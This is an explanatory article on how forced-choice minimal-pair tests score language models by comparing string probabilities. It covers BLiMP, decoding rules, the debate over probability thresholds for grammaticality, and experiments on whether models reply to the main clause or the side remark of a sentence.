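# Forced-choice minimal-pair tests of language models and the limits of fixed responses

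## How does a forced-choice minimal-pair test work?

A forced-choice minimal-pair test is a way to study what a language model has learned from text. A researcher writes a minimal pair, which is two strings that differ in one controlled respect, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". The researcher then computes the probability that the model assigns to each string, without asking the model a question or having it generate text. The researcher marks the model right on that item if the grammatical string has the higher probability, and wrong otherwise.

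The method comes from the study of grammar. Researchers have since used it on dialogue, translation and social bias. In these areas, each string has to stand for a meaning that people could word in many ways, and it is much less clear what the comparison measures.

### From tokens to a score

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common words are single tokens, but rarer words are often split into several. For example, Kauf and Ivanova (2023) note in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* that the tokeniser of BERT, an early Google model, splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". Given the tokens so far, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1.

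The probability of a whole string is the product of its next-token probabilities, as *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) sets out. Even a short, ordinary sentence has a tiny probability, because the total is shared among all possible sentences. Researchers therefore add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The sum is always negative, and the string whose sum is closer to zero is more probable.

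One minimal pair is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is" instead of "are". The subject is "keys", but "cabinet" comes right before the verb, so a model that only matched the verb to the nearest noun would favour "is". The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Token | "are" string | "is" string |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet (five tokens, multiplied) | 0.000000008 | 0.000000008 |
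| are / is | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| on | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| the | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| table | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| String probability | 2.4 × 10⁻¹² | 1.28 × 10⁻¹² |
| Log-probability (natural log) | −26.76 | −27.38 |
| Log-probability per token (nine tokens) | −2.97 | −3.04 |

The first five tokens are the same in both strings, so they cancel out. Most of the remaining difference comes from the verb, and a little comes from "on", to which this imaginary model gives a slightly higher probability after "are". The "are" string scores 0.63 higher, so the model gets this item right. A margin of 6 would count the same, since the usual score ignores the size of the margin.

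Accuracy is the share of pairs the model gets right. A model that gets 820 out of 1,000 right scores 82%, while random guessing would score about 50%. Models sometimes score well below 50%, which means that something in the material consistently leads them to choose the wrong string.

Two scoring formulas are standard. Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, call them LP and MeanLP:

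LP(s) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

MeanLP(s) = LP(s) / n

Here s is the string, x₁ to xₙ are its tokens, and the bar means "given". LP is the summed log-probability. MeanLP is the length-normalised version, meant to stop longer strings from losing merely because they are longer. When both strings have the same number of tokens, as in the table, the two formulas always pick the same winner. When the counts differ they may not, and on the English benchmark described below the three base models that Ide and colleagues tested scored between 2.5 and 2.9 points lower with MeanLP than with LP. (A base model has had training only in predicting text; an instruction-tuned model has had further training in following instructions and conversing.)

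Masked models such as BERT predict a hidden token from the words on both sides of it. To score a sentence with such a model, *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) proposes hiding one token at a time and summing the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens. Kauf and Ivanova found that this method scores words made of several tokens too highly. In "souvenir", for example, "so" is easy to guess when "uven" and "ir" are visible. Kauf and Ivanova correct for this by also hiding the later tokens of the same word.

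### From linguists' judgments to BLiMP

Linguists had tested people with such pairs for decades. The main behavioural evidence in generative grammar is the acceptability judgment, in which a native speaker reports whether a sentence sounds like something one can say. This method is hard to apply directly to a language model, because a model outputs a probability and there is no agreed cut-off below which a sentence counts as bad. Researchers can instead train a classifier on labelled sentences, but *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) points out that nobody can then tell how much of the classifier's performance comes from the original model and how much from the labels. Comparing the probabilities of two closely matched strings requires neither a cut-off nor extra training.

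Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, applied the comparison to subject-verb agreement. Their models were LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time and were standard before transformers. They collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with present-tense verbs. They gave a language model each sentence up to the verb and checked whether it gave the verb form that actually followed a higher probability than its singular or plural counterpart. For "The keys to the cabinet", the test is whether P(are) exceeds P(is).

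The language model erred on 6.78% of the sentences, but most of them were easy, with the subject right beside the verb or no misleading noun in between. The harder sentences contain what Linzen and colleagues call an agreement attractor, an intervening noun of the opposite number, like "cabinet" above. With a single attractor, the error rate of their small model rose to 32.6% on one sample, and a far larger model from Google did only slightly better on the same sentences, at 28.5%. A network of the same type trained explicitly to predict the verb's number erred on only 0.83% of all sentences. Linzen and colleagues concluded that learning to predict the next word was not enough to teach a network this kind of dependency, which was a fair conclusion about the language models of 2016.

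Hard constructions are rare in corpus sentences, and paired sentences can differ in uncontrolled ways. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, instead generated about 350,000 pairs from templates. The simplest template combines "the" with every noun from one list (author, pilot and so on) and every verb from another (laughs, smiles). They also compared the probabilities of whole sentences, as most later work has done, because a one-word comparison works only if the words before the verb determine which form is correct. A one-word comparison cannot handle "No students have ever lived here" against "Most students have ever lived here", where the sentences differ at the first word but the error appears only at "ever".

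They also gave the task to people, who saw both sentences on a screen and picked the more acceptable one. On simple agreement, their LSTM scored 94% and the participants scored 96%. When a prepositional phrase separated the subject and verb, as in "The farmer near the parents smiles", the LSTM fell to 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the participants fell to 85%.

BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, extends the recipe to a much larger part of English grammar. It has 67 sets of pairs, which Warstadt and colleagues call paradigms, with 1,000 pairs in each, so 67,000 in all. The paradigms fall into twelve groups, from agreement and irregular verb forms to the placement of words like "ever" and the limits on forming questions. For each paradigm a linguist wrote a template that fixes the order of the phrases in the good and the bad sentence. A script then fills the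 slots from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items, each with labels for its grammatical and semantic properties, so that a verb which needs an animate subject gets one. Out comes a pair like this one:

- These casseroles disgust Kayla.
- These casseroles disgusts Kayla.

The two sentences in a pair have the same number of vocabulary items and differ in at most one of them. Sometimes they differ only in word order. Some sentences are odd ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but the oddity appears in both members of the pair, which is the basic reason for comparing probabilities only within a pair.

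To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues showed five pairs from each paradigm to about twenty crowd workers. The majority agreed with the intended label on 96.4% of the pairs, and individual workers agreed 88.6% of the time. The researchers left out two further paradigms that failed the check. The best model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-2, scored 81.5%, compared with 69.8% for an LSTM and 61.2% for a simple model that counts five-word sequences.

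Whole-sentence scoring also counts the words after the critical word, which the one-word version ignores. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 0.12 and "are" 0.08 after "The keys to the cabinet", and so gets the verb wrong. If the sentence ends in "numerous", and the model gives that word 0.001 after "are" but 0.0001 after "is", the products are 0.00008 for "are" and 0.000012 for "is", so the model passes the whole-sentence test. These numbers are again invented, but the idea comes from Warstadt and colleagues. When they compared the methods on suitable parts of BLiMP, the averages were similar, but individual models' scores on individual phenomena shifted noticeably.

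### Where current models stand

Accuracy by this measure has changed surprisingly little since GPT-2. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) used summed log-probability to score seven open-weight base models, from Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model to Google's Gemma 4, on the original BLiMP pairs. Accuracies ranged from 78.4% to 81.9%. An attractor inside a relative clause still lowered these models' accuracy by a median of 22 points.

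The seven-year plateau comes at least partly from how the test scores models, so it doesn't show that their grammar failed to improve. White and Arase also asked each model whether a sentence was grammatically acceptable and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". On pairs they had regenerated themselves, this scoring raised the largest Qwen2.5 base model from 76.6% to 85.9% and the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 from 58.9% to 88.3%. The 22-point attractor penalty shrank to 4 points when they preceded each string with a sentence stating that the next one is grammatically acceptable. They suspect that after instruction tuning, the probability of a bare sentence reflects the habits of dialogue as much as grammar.

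A forced-choice prompt differs from a forced-choice test, despite the similar name. The prompt shows the model both strings and asks it to choose one. Ide and colleagues used the instruction "Which one is acceptable? Respond with A or B as your answer", followed by the two sentences, labelled A and B. They shuffled the order of the sentences and restricted the output to the two letters. In the forced-choice test, the model processes each string separately, without a question. The prompt requires it to understand a question about grammar, compare two sentences, and map its answer to a letter, and a model that handles the grammar correctly can still fail at any of these steps.

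For the 2024 models, scores from prompting and from summed log-probability differed by several points, and neither method consistently produced the higher score. The base model Mixtral scored 76.5% with the prompt and 82.5% with summed log-probability, while the instruction-tuned Llama 3 scored 81.9% with the prompt and 77.1% with summed log-probability.

Newer models score much higher on the prompt. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) gave a forced-choice prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash for the 348 BLiMP pairs that have human judgments. The three models agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of the pairs. Ten open models of up to 9 billion parameters got between 66.1% and 82.5% of the same pairs right by log-probability, but these are different, smaller models, so the gap cannot be attributed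 to the test method alone. The human judges backed the official label on all but 19 of the 348 pairs, so a system that always chose the label would also score about 95%. On the pairs where people do reject the label, the three models detected the problem 9% to 20% of the time, compared with 47% for a single human judge.

### Scoring a string and writing one

So far, the researcher has supplied the strings and the model has scored them. Most people use language models to generate text instead. Generation uses the same next-token probabilities, but it also needs a decoding rule, which picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats.

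Suppose a model is given "I left the keys on the" and, in this simplified example, assigns the next token a probability of 0.5 for "table", 0.3 for "counter", 0.15 for "desk" and 0.05 for "roof". Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it would produce "table" on every run. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) therefore classes it as deterministic. Plain sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would produce "roof" in about one run in twenty.

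Temperature reshapes the distribution before the draw. The model's raw scores for the tokens, called logits, go through the formula

p(token) = exp(u / t) / (sum of exp(u′ / t) over all tokens)

where u is the token's logit, u′ runs over the logits of the whole vocabulary, and t is the temperature. At t = 1 nothing changes. At t = 0.5 the four probabilities become roughly 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01, and as t approaches zero the rule turns into greedy decoding.

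Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities. With p = 0.9, the set here is "table", "counter" and "desk", so "roof" can't be chosen. They introduced the cut because GPT-2 got stuck repeating itself when they searched for highly probable continuations, and drifted into nonsense when they sampled from its full distribution. They traced the nonsense to the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that together hold a fair amount of probability.

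The forced-choice test defined above uses the model's unaltered probabilities, so none of these settings affects it. "I left the keys on the roof" keeps its score even under a decoding rule that would never produce it. The test can also compare two continuations that the model would not produce. In the worked example, "are" had a probability of 0.12 and "is" had 0.08. If "were" had the highest probability, at 0.3, greedy decoding would choose it over both.

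This hardly matters for agreement, because the rule concerns the choice between "are" and "is", and each word stands only for itself. In a conversation, someone might say, "My sister, who lives in Leeds, has bought a bakery." The main point, which linguists call the at-issue content, is that she has bought a bakery, and where she lives is a side remark. To test whether a model tracks the difference, a researcher might write two replies (both invented here), "Oh, what kind of bakery?" and "Oh, which part of Leeds?" As before, the researcher sums the log-probabilities of the tokens in each reply, given the remark, and counts the model right if the first reply has the higher total.

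But a listener who took up the main point could also have replied "Good for her!", "Has she baked before?" or "I thought she was a dentist." The researcher is interested in all of these replies together, but the test scores only one of them, against one of the many possible replies about Leeds. If the bakery question scores lower, the model may have missed the main point, or it may have put its probability on "Good for her!" This leaves open what the two chosen strings represent.

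## When is it sound to compare the probabilities of two fixed sentences?

Comparing the probabilities of two sentences is evidence about grammar only when grammar is the main reason they differ. BLiMP's designers relied on this when they put the same odd content in both sentences of a pair. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this reasoning in a small mathematical model of how people produce sentences. The model shows which pairs are safe to compare and why some that look closely matched are not.

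### Messages and mistakes

In this framework, a speaker starts with a message, such as the fact that the moon is coming out. The speaker then puts it into words, usually correctly but occasionally with a mistake. Several messages could lead to the same string, so the string's probability adds up all the routes to it:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over every message m and both values of g

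Here s is the string, and g is 1 if the speaker follows the rules of grammar and 0 if the speaker makes a mistake. P(m) is how likely a speaker is to express the message m.

To keep the mathematics simple, Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one correct string. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" describe the same event, but they count as two messages because a message includes the choice of wording. A string is grammatical if it is the correct string for some message, so an ungrammatical string can only come from a mistake.

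Hu and colleagues also assume that mistakes are rare and that a sentence with a mistake usually stays close to the correct one. At each step, a speaker makes a mistake with a small probability ε, and it could be any of K different mistakes. A string one mistake away from the correct wording therefore has about ε/K times the probability of the message, and a string two mistakes away has about (ε/K)² times. With invented values of ε = 0.01 and K = 10, each mistake would make a string 1,000 times less probable.

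For a grammatical and an ungrammatical string that differ by one mistake or carry different messages, the comparison then comes down to this:

log [P(good) / P(bad)] ≈ log P(message of good) − log P(message of bad) + log(K / ε)

The "message of bad" is whatever the speaker most likely meant to say. The last term is the penalty for the mistake, and it always favours the grammatical string. If both strings have the same message, the first two terms cancel and only this penalty remains.

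Hu and colleagues therefore define a minimal pair more strictly than most researchers do. One string must express a message correctly. The other must be ungrammatical and almost certainly a failed attempt at the same message, with only one mistake.

The approximation holds only if mistakes are about equally likely whatever the message, which may not be true for sentences with several nested clauses. The grammatical string also must not be one or two mistakes away from much more common sentences, or some of its probability will come from people who meant to say something else.

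### Eight strings about the moon

Hu and colleagues illustrate the framework with the eight strings that combine "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". The table lists each of the other five with the grammatical strings you can make from it by swapping one word.

| Ungrammatical string | Grammatical strings one swap away |
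|---|---|
| The moon emerge | The moon emerges; The moons emerge |
| The moons emerges | The moon emerges; The moons emerge |
| A moon emerge | A moon emerges |
| A moons emerges | A moon emerges |
| A moons emerge | The moons emerge |

People on Earth have more reason to mention the moon than a moon, and they seldom mention several moons. GPT-2's probabilities reflect both grammar and how likely people are to express each message. On average, the three grammatical strings had higher log-probabilities than the other five, but GPT-2 assigned a lower probability to the grammatical "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge".

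Suppose a model makes a sentence a thousand times less probable when its verb doesn't agree with its subject. If the message about the moon has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the message about several moons has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, then "The moon emerges" gets about 10⁻⁶, "The moon emerge" about 10⁻⁹ and "The moons emerge" about 10⁻¹⁰. The ungrammatical string is about ten times as probable as "The moons emerge", even though the model penalises the mistake heavily.

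Hu and colleagues count "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge", which differ by one letter, among the seven minimal pairs in the table. Their own definition seems to exclude this pair, because "The moon emerge" is much more likely to be a failed attempt at "The moon emerges" than at "The moons emerge". So it isn't enough for two strings to differ in one word. Ordinary agreement pairs can have a milder form of the same problem, since "The keys is on the table" could be a slip for "The key is on the table". In BLiMP's "These casseroles disgusts Kayla", "these" makes such a slip less likely, because someone who meant a single casserole would have had to make two mistakes.

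Another of their examples is more obviously mismatched:

- Cordelia went to the store herself.
- He went to the store herself.

The first sentence is grammatical, but people rarely mention anyone named Cordelia. The second is probably a failed attempt at "He went to the store himself" or "She went to the store herself", both of which are common messages. A model that gives the second sentence a higher probability may still have learned how "herself" works. Comparing the two probabilities can't show whether it has, because the sentences differ in who went to the store as well as in grammar.

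### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from the framework and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used two base models for each language, a version of GPT-2 and a larger Llama 3 model.

The first prediction is that the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair are correlated, because both depend on the same message. If probability depended on grammar alone, every ungrammatical sentence would have a probability near zero. The correlation should also weaken as the two sentences differ more in meaning. Hu and colleagues estimated this difference with a separate model that represents each sentence as a list of numbers, giving similar lists to sentences with similar meanings.

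The correlation was strong and positive in both languages, and it generally fell as the difference in meaning grew. This result rules out the idea that string probability measures only grammar. It is weaker support for the rest of the framework, because two sentences that share nearly all their words would have similar probabilities even under a model based only on word frequency.

The second prediction is that, for well-matched pairs, the gap between people's acceptability ratings of the two sentences should correlate with the gap between the sentences' log-probabilities. How acceptable people find a sentence depends partly on whether its message is plausible. Plausibility affects both sentences in such a pair equally, so both gaps should mostly reflect the mistake.

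To test this, Hu and colleagues used existing ratings, on a seven-point scale, of sentences that people had read one at a time. The English data had 1,883 pairs from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and the Chinese data had 213 pairs from a syntax textbook. The sentences in some pairs had little in common. For example, one pair matched "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence" with a sentence about falling apples. Hu and colleagues dropped roughly a quarter of the pairs, those whose wording differed most.

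The two gaps correlated in both languages. The framework also implies that this correlation should be weaker in poorly matched pairs. It was weaker in English, but there was no clear sign of this in Chinese. The Chinese set was small, and its pairs covered a narrower range of distances in meaning, so the Chinese result is weak evidence for or against this prediction.

To test the third prediction, Hu and colleagues ignored the pairing, pooled all the English sentences, and measured how well probability separated the grammatical ones from the ungrammatical ones. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. A value of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation. The framework predicts that separation may be poor, because two sentences drawn at random usually have different messages.

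None of the five scoring formulas tested reached an AUC above 0.75. The formulas included summed log-probability, the length-normalised version, and one that also corrects for how common each word is. On matched pairs, the same models scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80% of the time. The gap between the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of matching, because 0.75 is the best result from any formula and the pool included sentences from outside the matched sets.

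### The dispute over a threshold

Critics had already cited this overlap against the method. An earlier paper, co-written by Hu, had reported near-perfect scores for language models on sentence pairs and described their grammatical abilities as human-like. In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that people and models had been tested by different standards. The people had judged one sentence at a time, while the models only had to assign one sentence a higher probability than another.

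They argued that a sentence either breaks a rule of grammar or doesn't, and that nobody needs a second sentence to find out. If probability is informative about grammar, some probability cut-off should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They searched the earlier team's data for the best possible cut-off, which classified 60% of the sentences correctly for OpenAI's davinci2 and 58% for its davinci3. The same three critics call a model's need for a comparison "an inherent discrepancy from humans", in a passage that Hu and colleagues quote.

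Hu and colleagues agree that the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap, but they don't think this shows a lack of grammatical knowledge. A model that had learned grammar very well could show the same overlap, because the difference in probability between two messages can easily be larger than the drop caused by a grammatical mistake.

No cut-off on raw string probability can perfectly separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. A language has infinitely many grammatical sentences, because a speaker can always add another clause, but the probabilities of all strings can sum to at most 1. Suppose some ungrammatical string has a probability of one in a billion. At most a billion strings can be that probable, so infinitely many grammatical sentences must be less probable.

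They also argue that a fair comparison can use different tests for people and models. They point out that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. Training teaches a language model to predict text that people write, so its string probabilities are not judgments about grammar.

They find it counterintuitive that language models almost always write grammatical sentences, yet assign probabilities that separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences so poorly. The framework suggests an explanation. If the chance of a mistake is about ε for every message, nearly everything the model writes will be grammatical, but a common message with a mistake can still be more probable than a rare message expressed correctly.

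Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, then extended the objection to sentence pairs. They took 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the endings. "Water cold" breaks the rules of English word order. "Cold tears" and "cold laptops" are both grammatical, but the first is strange and the second makes no sense as a drink. If a drop in probability specifically indicated bad grammar, "water cold" should have produced the largest drop.

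The merely strange endings lowered probability about as much as the word-order errors in seven of the eight models, and more in the eighth. The nonsensical endings lowered it more than the word-order errors in all eight. The experiment covered only one kind of grammatical error, and the researchers note that it may be unusually easy for multilingual models to accept, since adjectives often follow nouns in Spanish.

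They compare low probability to a look of disgust. If every bad dish in an experiment has too much salt, disgust will track the salt, but outside the experiment it could also mean too much oregano. This is a good argument against inferring bad grammar from low probability alone, and Hu and colleagues' framework leads to the same conclusion, since "cold laptops" is grammatical but a very unlikely message. The argument is much weaker against comparing a well-matched pair. If the researcher is sure that two dishes differ only in salt, a diner's reactions do show whether the diner notices salt.

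The critics could still be right that models have no way to tell whether a single sentence is grammatical. Two studies from 2026 looked for a distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the hidden states of six base models to distinguish ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled.

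The probe then distinguished unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences on standard grammar benchmarks better than length-normalised probability did. It was worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, which suggests that it detected grammar more than content. Its scores correlated only weakly to moderately with log-probability, between 0.09 and 0.47 depending on the model and benchmark.

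In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) used an even simpler probe and found a signal for grammaticality in all 25 models they examined. To check that the probe wasn't just detecting probability, they trained it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Its average accuracy fell by no more than 3.19 percentage points in any model. Even so, applying a fixed cut-off to the probe's output was generally less accurate than comparing probabilities within pairs.

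These results answer part of the objection. Models contain information about whether a single sentence is grammatical, and string probability is a poor way to extract it. But a probe can't show that a model uses this information when it generates text, and the paired comparison is still usually the more accurate test.

### What follows for replies

Hu and colleagues apply their framework only to grammar. Extending it to replies is an inference, but it takes only a few steps. Consider again the remark "My sister, who lives in Leeds, has bought a bakery", and the two replies "Oh, what kind of bakery?" and "Oh, which part of Leeds?" Both replies are grammatical, so the cost of a mistake drops out of the comparison and only the messages are left:

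log [P(reply A) / P(reply B)] ≈ log P(message A | remark) − log P(message B | remark)

In a grammar pair, the researcher keeps the message constant so that its effect on the two probabilities cancels in their ratio. Here the two replies have to say different things, because the researcher wants to know whether the model prefers to take up the main point. The ratio therefore also depends on how likely each message is for other reasons.

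Tests of world knowledge show how other influences can decide a comparison between two grammatical sentences. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested whether models give merely unlikely events a higher probability than impossible ones. Under some conditions, every model they tested did worse than chance. The models favoured sentences such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" over the same sentence ending in "the explorer". An explorer could write a parking ticket and a brake could not, but a brake is more closely related to cars.

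The framework counts each wording of a reply as a separate message. The probability of the bakery reply therefore depends on how often the model addresses the main point, how often it then asks what kind of bakery it is, and how often it asks in exactly these words. Only the first of these is relevant to the researcher's question. The numbers below are invented.

| | Bakery reply | Leeds reply |
|---|---|---|
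| Model takes up this part of the remark | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| It then asks this question | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| It uses these exact words | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Probability of the reply | 0.0009 | 0.002 |

This imaginary model takes up the main point nine times out of ten, yet it fails the item. This happens because people could say many things about a new bakery, so any one question about it is fairly unlikely, while most people who respond to the mention of Leeds would ask roughly the same thing. If the researcher replaces the wording of the bakery question, which the model would use a twentieth of the time, with one it would use a fifth of the time, the reply's probability rises to 0.0036. The model then passes, although it takes up the main point as often as before.

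## How far can the researcher's wording decide the result?

The bakery example used invented numbers, but the same problem occurs with real models. Kim, Yu and Ettinger (2022), in *No, they did not*, tested whether models reply to the main point of a sentence. Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, tested whether models refer back to something that, according to the previous sentence, doesn't exist. Both teams wrote the continuations by hand and then examined how much their results depended on the wording.

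### The main point and the side remark

Kim and colleagues explain their test with this sentence:

- The nurse, who has interest in French cuisine, adopted a rescue dog.

The words between the commas are an appositive relative clause, which adds information about the nurse without helping to identify which nurse the speaker means. The rest is the main clause. It expresses the main point, or at-issue content, which is that the nurse adopted a dog.

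Koev's *Notions of At-issueness* describes several attempts to define a main point, or at-issue content, more exactly. On one account, at-issue content is whatever addresses the question the conversation is about. On another, it is the claim the speaker puts forward for the listener to accept or reject. The second account gives a test, because a listener who simply says "No" should be rejecting the at-issue content.

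Suppose someone says that a nurse, who has an interest in French cuisine, adopted a dog. "No, he did not" is a natural reply, and it denies that he adopted the dog. "No, he does not" would deny his interest in French cuisine, and it sounds odd. Both replies use ellipsis, leaving out most of the verb phrase, and the auxiliary verb that remains, "did" or "does", shows which clause the speaker is rejecting. Someone who wants to object to the side remark about French cuisine would more naturally interrupt first, with a phrase like "Hey, wait a minute".

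Wording affects the result even when linguists apply the test to people. Koev discusses the sentence "My friend Sophie, a classical violinist, performed a piece by Mozart". Replying "No, she's not" is a poor way to deny that Sophie is a violinist, but "Sophie isn't a classical violinist" is fine. So the test concerns short replies that depend on the previous sentence and doesn't show that people avoid contradicting side remarks in general.

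In one experiment in *Experimental Evidence for the Truth Conditional Contribution and Shifting Information Status*, Syrett and Koev (2014) had 42 students read short exchanges and choose how the second speaker should begin an objection. When the objection was to a side remark, the students chose "Hey, wait a minute" over "That's not true" 77% of the time. When it was to the main clause, they chose "Hey, wait a minute" 54.4% of the time. Syrett and Koev suggest that people also use the phrase to soften a disagreement or show surprise, so it doesn't reliably signal an objection to a side remark.

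In another experiment, 38 students chose between two direct rejections, such as "No, she didn't" and "No, she's not". They chose the one aimed at the main clause 73.9% of the time. The rate was 78.9% when the relative clause was in the middle of the sentence, like the one about French cuisine, but 64.5% when it was at the end, which suggests that a side remark can become part of the main point when it comes last. These students were also choosing between fixed replies, so their answers are a fair benchmark for a forced-choice test but don't show what they would have said themselves.

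### Testing models with "No, he did not"

Kim and colleagues built 300 sentences on the same pattern as the one about the nurse. The side remark and the main clause had to call for different auxiliaries, because otherwise a short reply could have rejected either one. The researchers took six auxiliaries, including "did", "does", "has" and "is", and made ten sentences for each of the 30 ways to assign one auxiliary to the side remark and a different one to the main clause. Each auxiliary therefore fits the main clause as often as it fits the side remark.

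The items are written like dialogue in a novel. Marco says the sentence, and Ellie replies "No, he did not" or "Wait no, he does not". A plainer script format gave similar results where the researchers tried it. They tested six models that were common at the time. Five were masked models, including BERT and its later variant RoBERTa, and the sixth was DistilGPT2, which predicts text from left to right. Three of the six, including DistilGPT2, were distilled, meaning they were small models trained to imitate larger ones.

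Their first test compared the length-normalised log-probabilities of replies that began with "No" and "Wait no", keeping the auxiliary the same. Every model preferred "No", whichever clause the reply rejected. If the models had behaved like Syrett and Koev's students, they would usually have preferred "Wait no" when the reply rejected the side remark.

This could mean that the models had not learned how people object to side remarks. Kim and colleagues recognised that "No" could also have won because it is a much more common way to begin a reply. They also doubted whether the comparison was fair to masked models when one string was longer than the other. And counting wins can't show whether the preference for "No" weakened when the reply concerned the side remark, which would have been a sign of some sensitivity.

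They therefore tested the auxiliary instead. For the masked models, they hid the verb in "he ___ not" and compared the probabilities of the two auxiliaries that fitted the sentence, which were "did" and "does" in the nurse example. For DistilGPT2, they compared the whole strings. All six models chose the main clause's auxiliary more than half the time. BERT and RoBERTa chose it almost always, more often than the students, who chose it 78.9% of the time for sentences of this kind.

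Starting the reply with "Wait no" should make the side remark a more acceptable target. It lowered the share of main-clause choices in most of the models, but only slightly. The drop was statistically significant at the 5% level in four of the six.

The main clause also ends later than the side remark, so a model that favoured the most recent verb would pass. To check this, Kim and colleagues joined the two verb phrases with "and", as in "The nurse has interest in French cuisine and adopted a rescue dog". Both phrases then belong to the main point, so any preference for the later one must come from something other than at-issueness. Most of the models chose the later verb about half the time, and DistilGPT2 favoured the earlier one. BERT and RoBERTa still favoured the later verb, but much less than they had favoured the main clause. Recency therefore explains at most part of these two models'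 preference.

A probe of the models' hidden states also distinguished words in the side remark from words in the main clause with at least 99% accuracy in every model. This result adds little, because the commas and the word "who" make the distinction easy.

### "Did" and "does" win in either clause

The results so far suggest that all six models prefer to address the main point to some degree. But comparing "did" with "does" doesn't test the other auxiliaries. Kim and colleagues therefore ranked all six auxiliaries by probability. Only two fit each sentence, so a model that understands the ellipsis should rank those two highest.

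Even the best models ranked the two correct auxiliaries above the other four only 20% to 30% of the time. Picking two of the six at random would succeed about 7% of the time, so the models had learned a little. When a wrong auxiliary reached the top two, it was often a common one such as "did", "does" or "is". Kim and colleagues cite a count of real examples of this kind of ellipsis in which forms of "do" made up 44% and forms of "be" 22%.

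In an easier version of the test, a model passed whenever its most probable auxiliary was acceptable. BERT and RoBERTa passed nearly every time, and the distilled models rarely did. The scoring favored BERT and RoBERTa because it always accepted the auxiliary for the main clause, which they almost always chose.

Kim and colleagues then broke down the main-clause results by verb. The distilled models strongly preferred whichever clause called for "did" or "does", whether it was the main clause or the side remark, so their choice depended mostly on the verb. The verb also made a large difference for XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, but a much smaller one for BERT and RoBERTa, which chose the main clause regardless of its auxiliary. For most models, the verb mattered far more than whether the reply began with "No" or "Wait no".

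A model's preference for a verb can hide its preference for a clause. Suppose a model gives "did" five times the probability of "has", all else being equal, and doubles the probability of whichever auxiliary corresponds to the main clause. Even when that auxiliary is "has", "did" is still 2.5 times as probable, so a forced choice between the two would not reveal the preference for the main clause.

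| Auxiliary for the main clause | Auxiliary for the side remark | Ratio of "did" to "has" | Clause the model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| did | has | 10 to 1 | Main clause |
| has | did | 5 to 2 | Side remark |

This model scores 50%, the same as a model unaffected by the clauses. If "did" were only 1.5 times as probable as "has", the ratios would be 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 2, and the model would score 100%. Its sensitivity to the main clause is the same in both cases. The score measures only how often that sensitivity outweighs the difference in probability between the verbs.

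A researcher could recover the hidden effect from the size of the margins. In the table, the auxiliary for the main clause is 10 times as probable as its rival in one row and 0.4 times as probable in the other. Multiplying the two numbers cancels the preference for "did" and gives 4. The square root of 4 is 2, which is the original doubling.

The example also shows why the earlier finding still partly holds despite the breakdown. Because Kim and colleagues used every pair of auxiliaries in both orders, a fixed preference for certain verbs would produce an average score of 50%. The distilled models scored above that, so the clause probably had some influence on them too, but it decided far fewer items than the overall figures suggested.

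### Three faults of a fixed reply

A hand-written reply can mislead in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

As in the bakery example, the test uses one wording to represent many possible replies. It counts "No, he did not" but not "No, he didn't", "That's not true" or "I thought it was a cat", and Kim and colleagues' design does not account for this.

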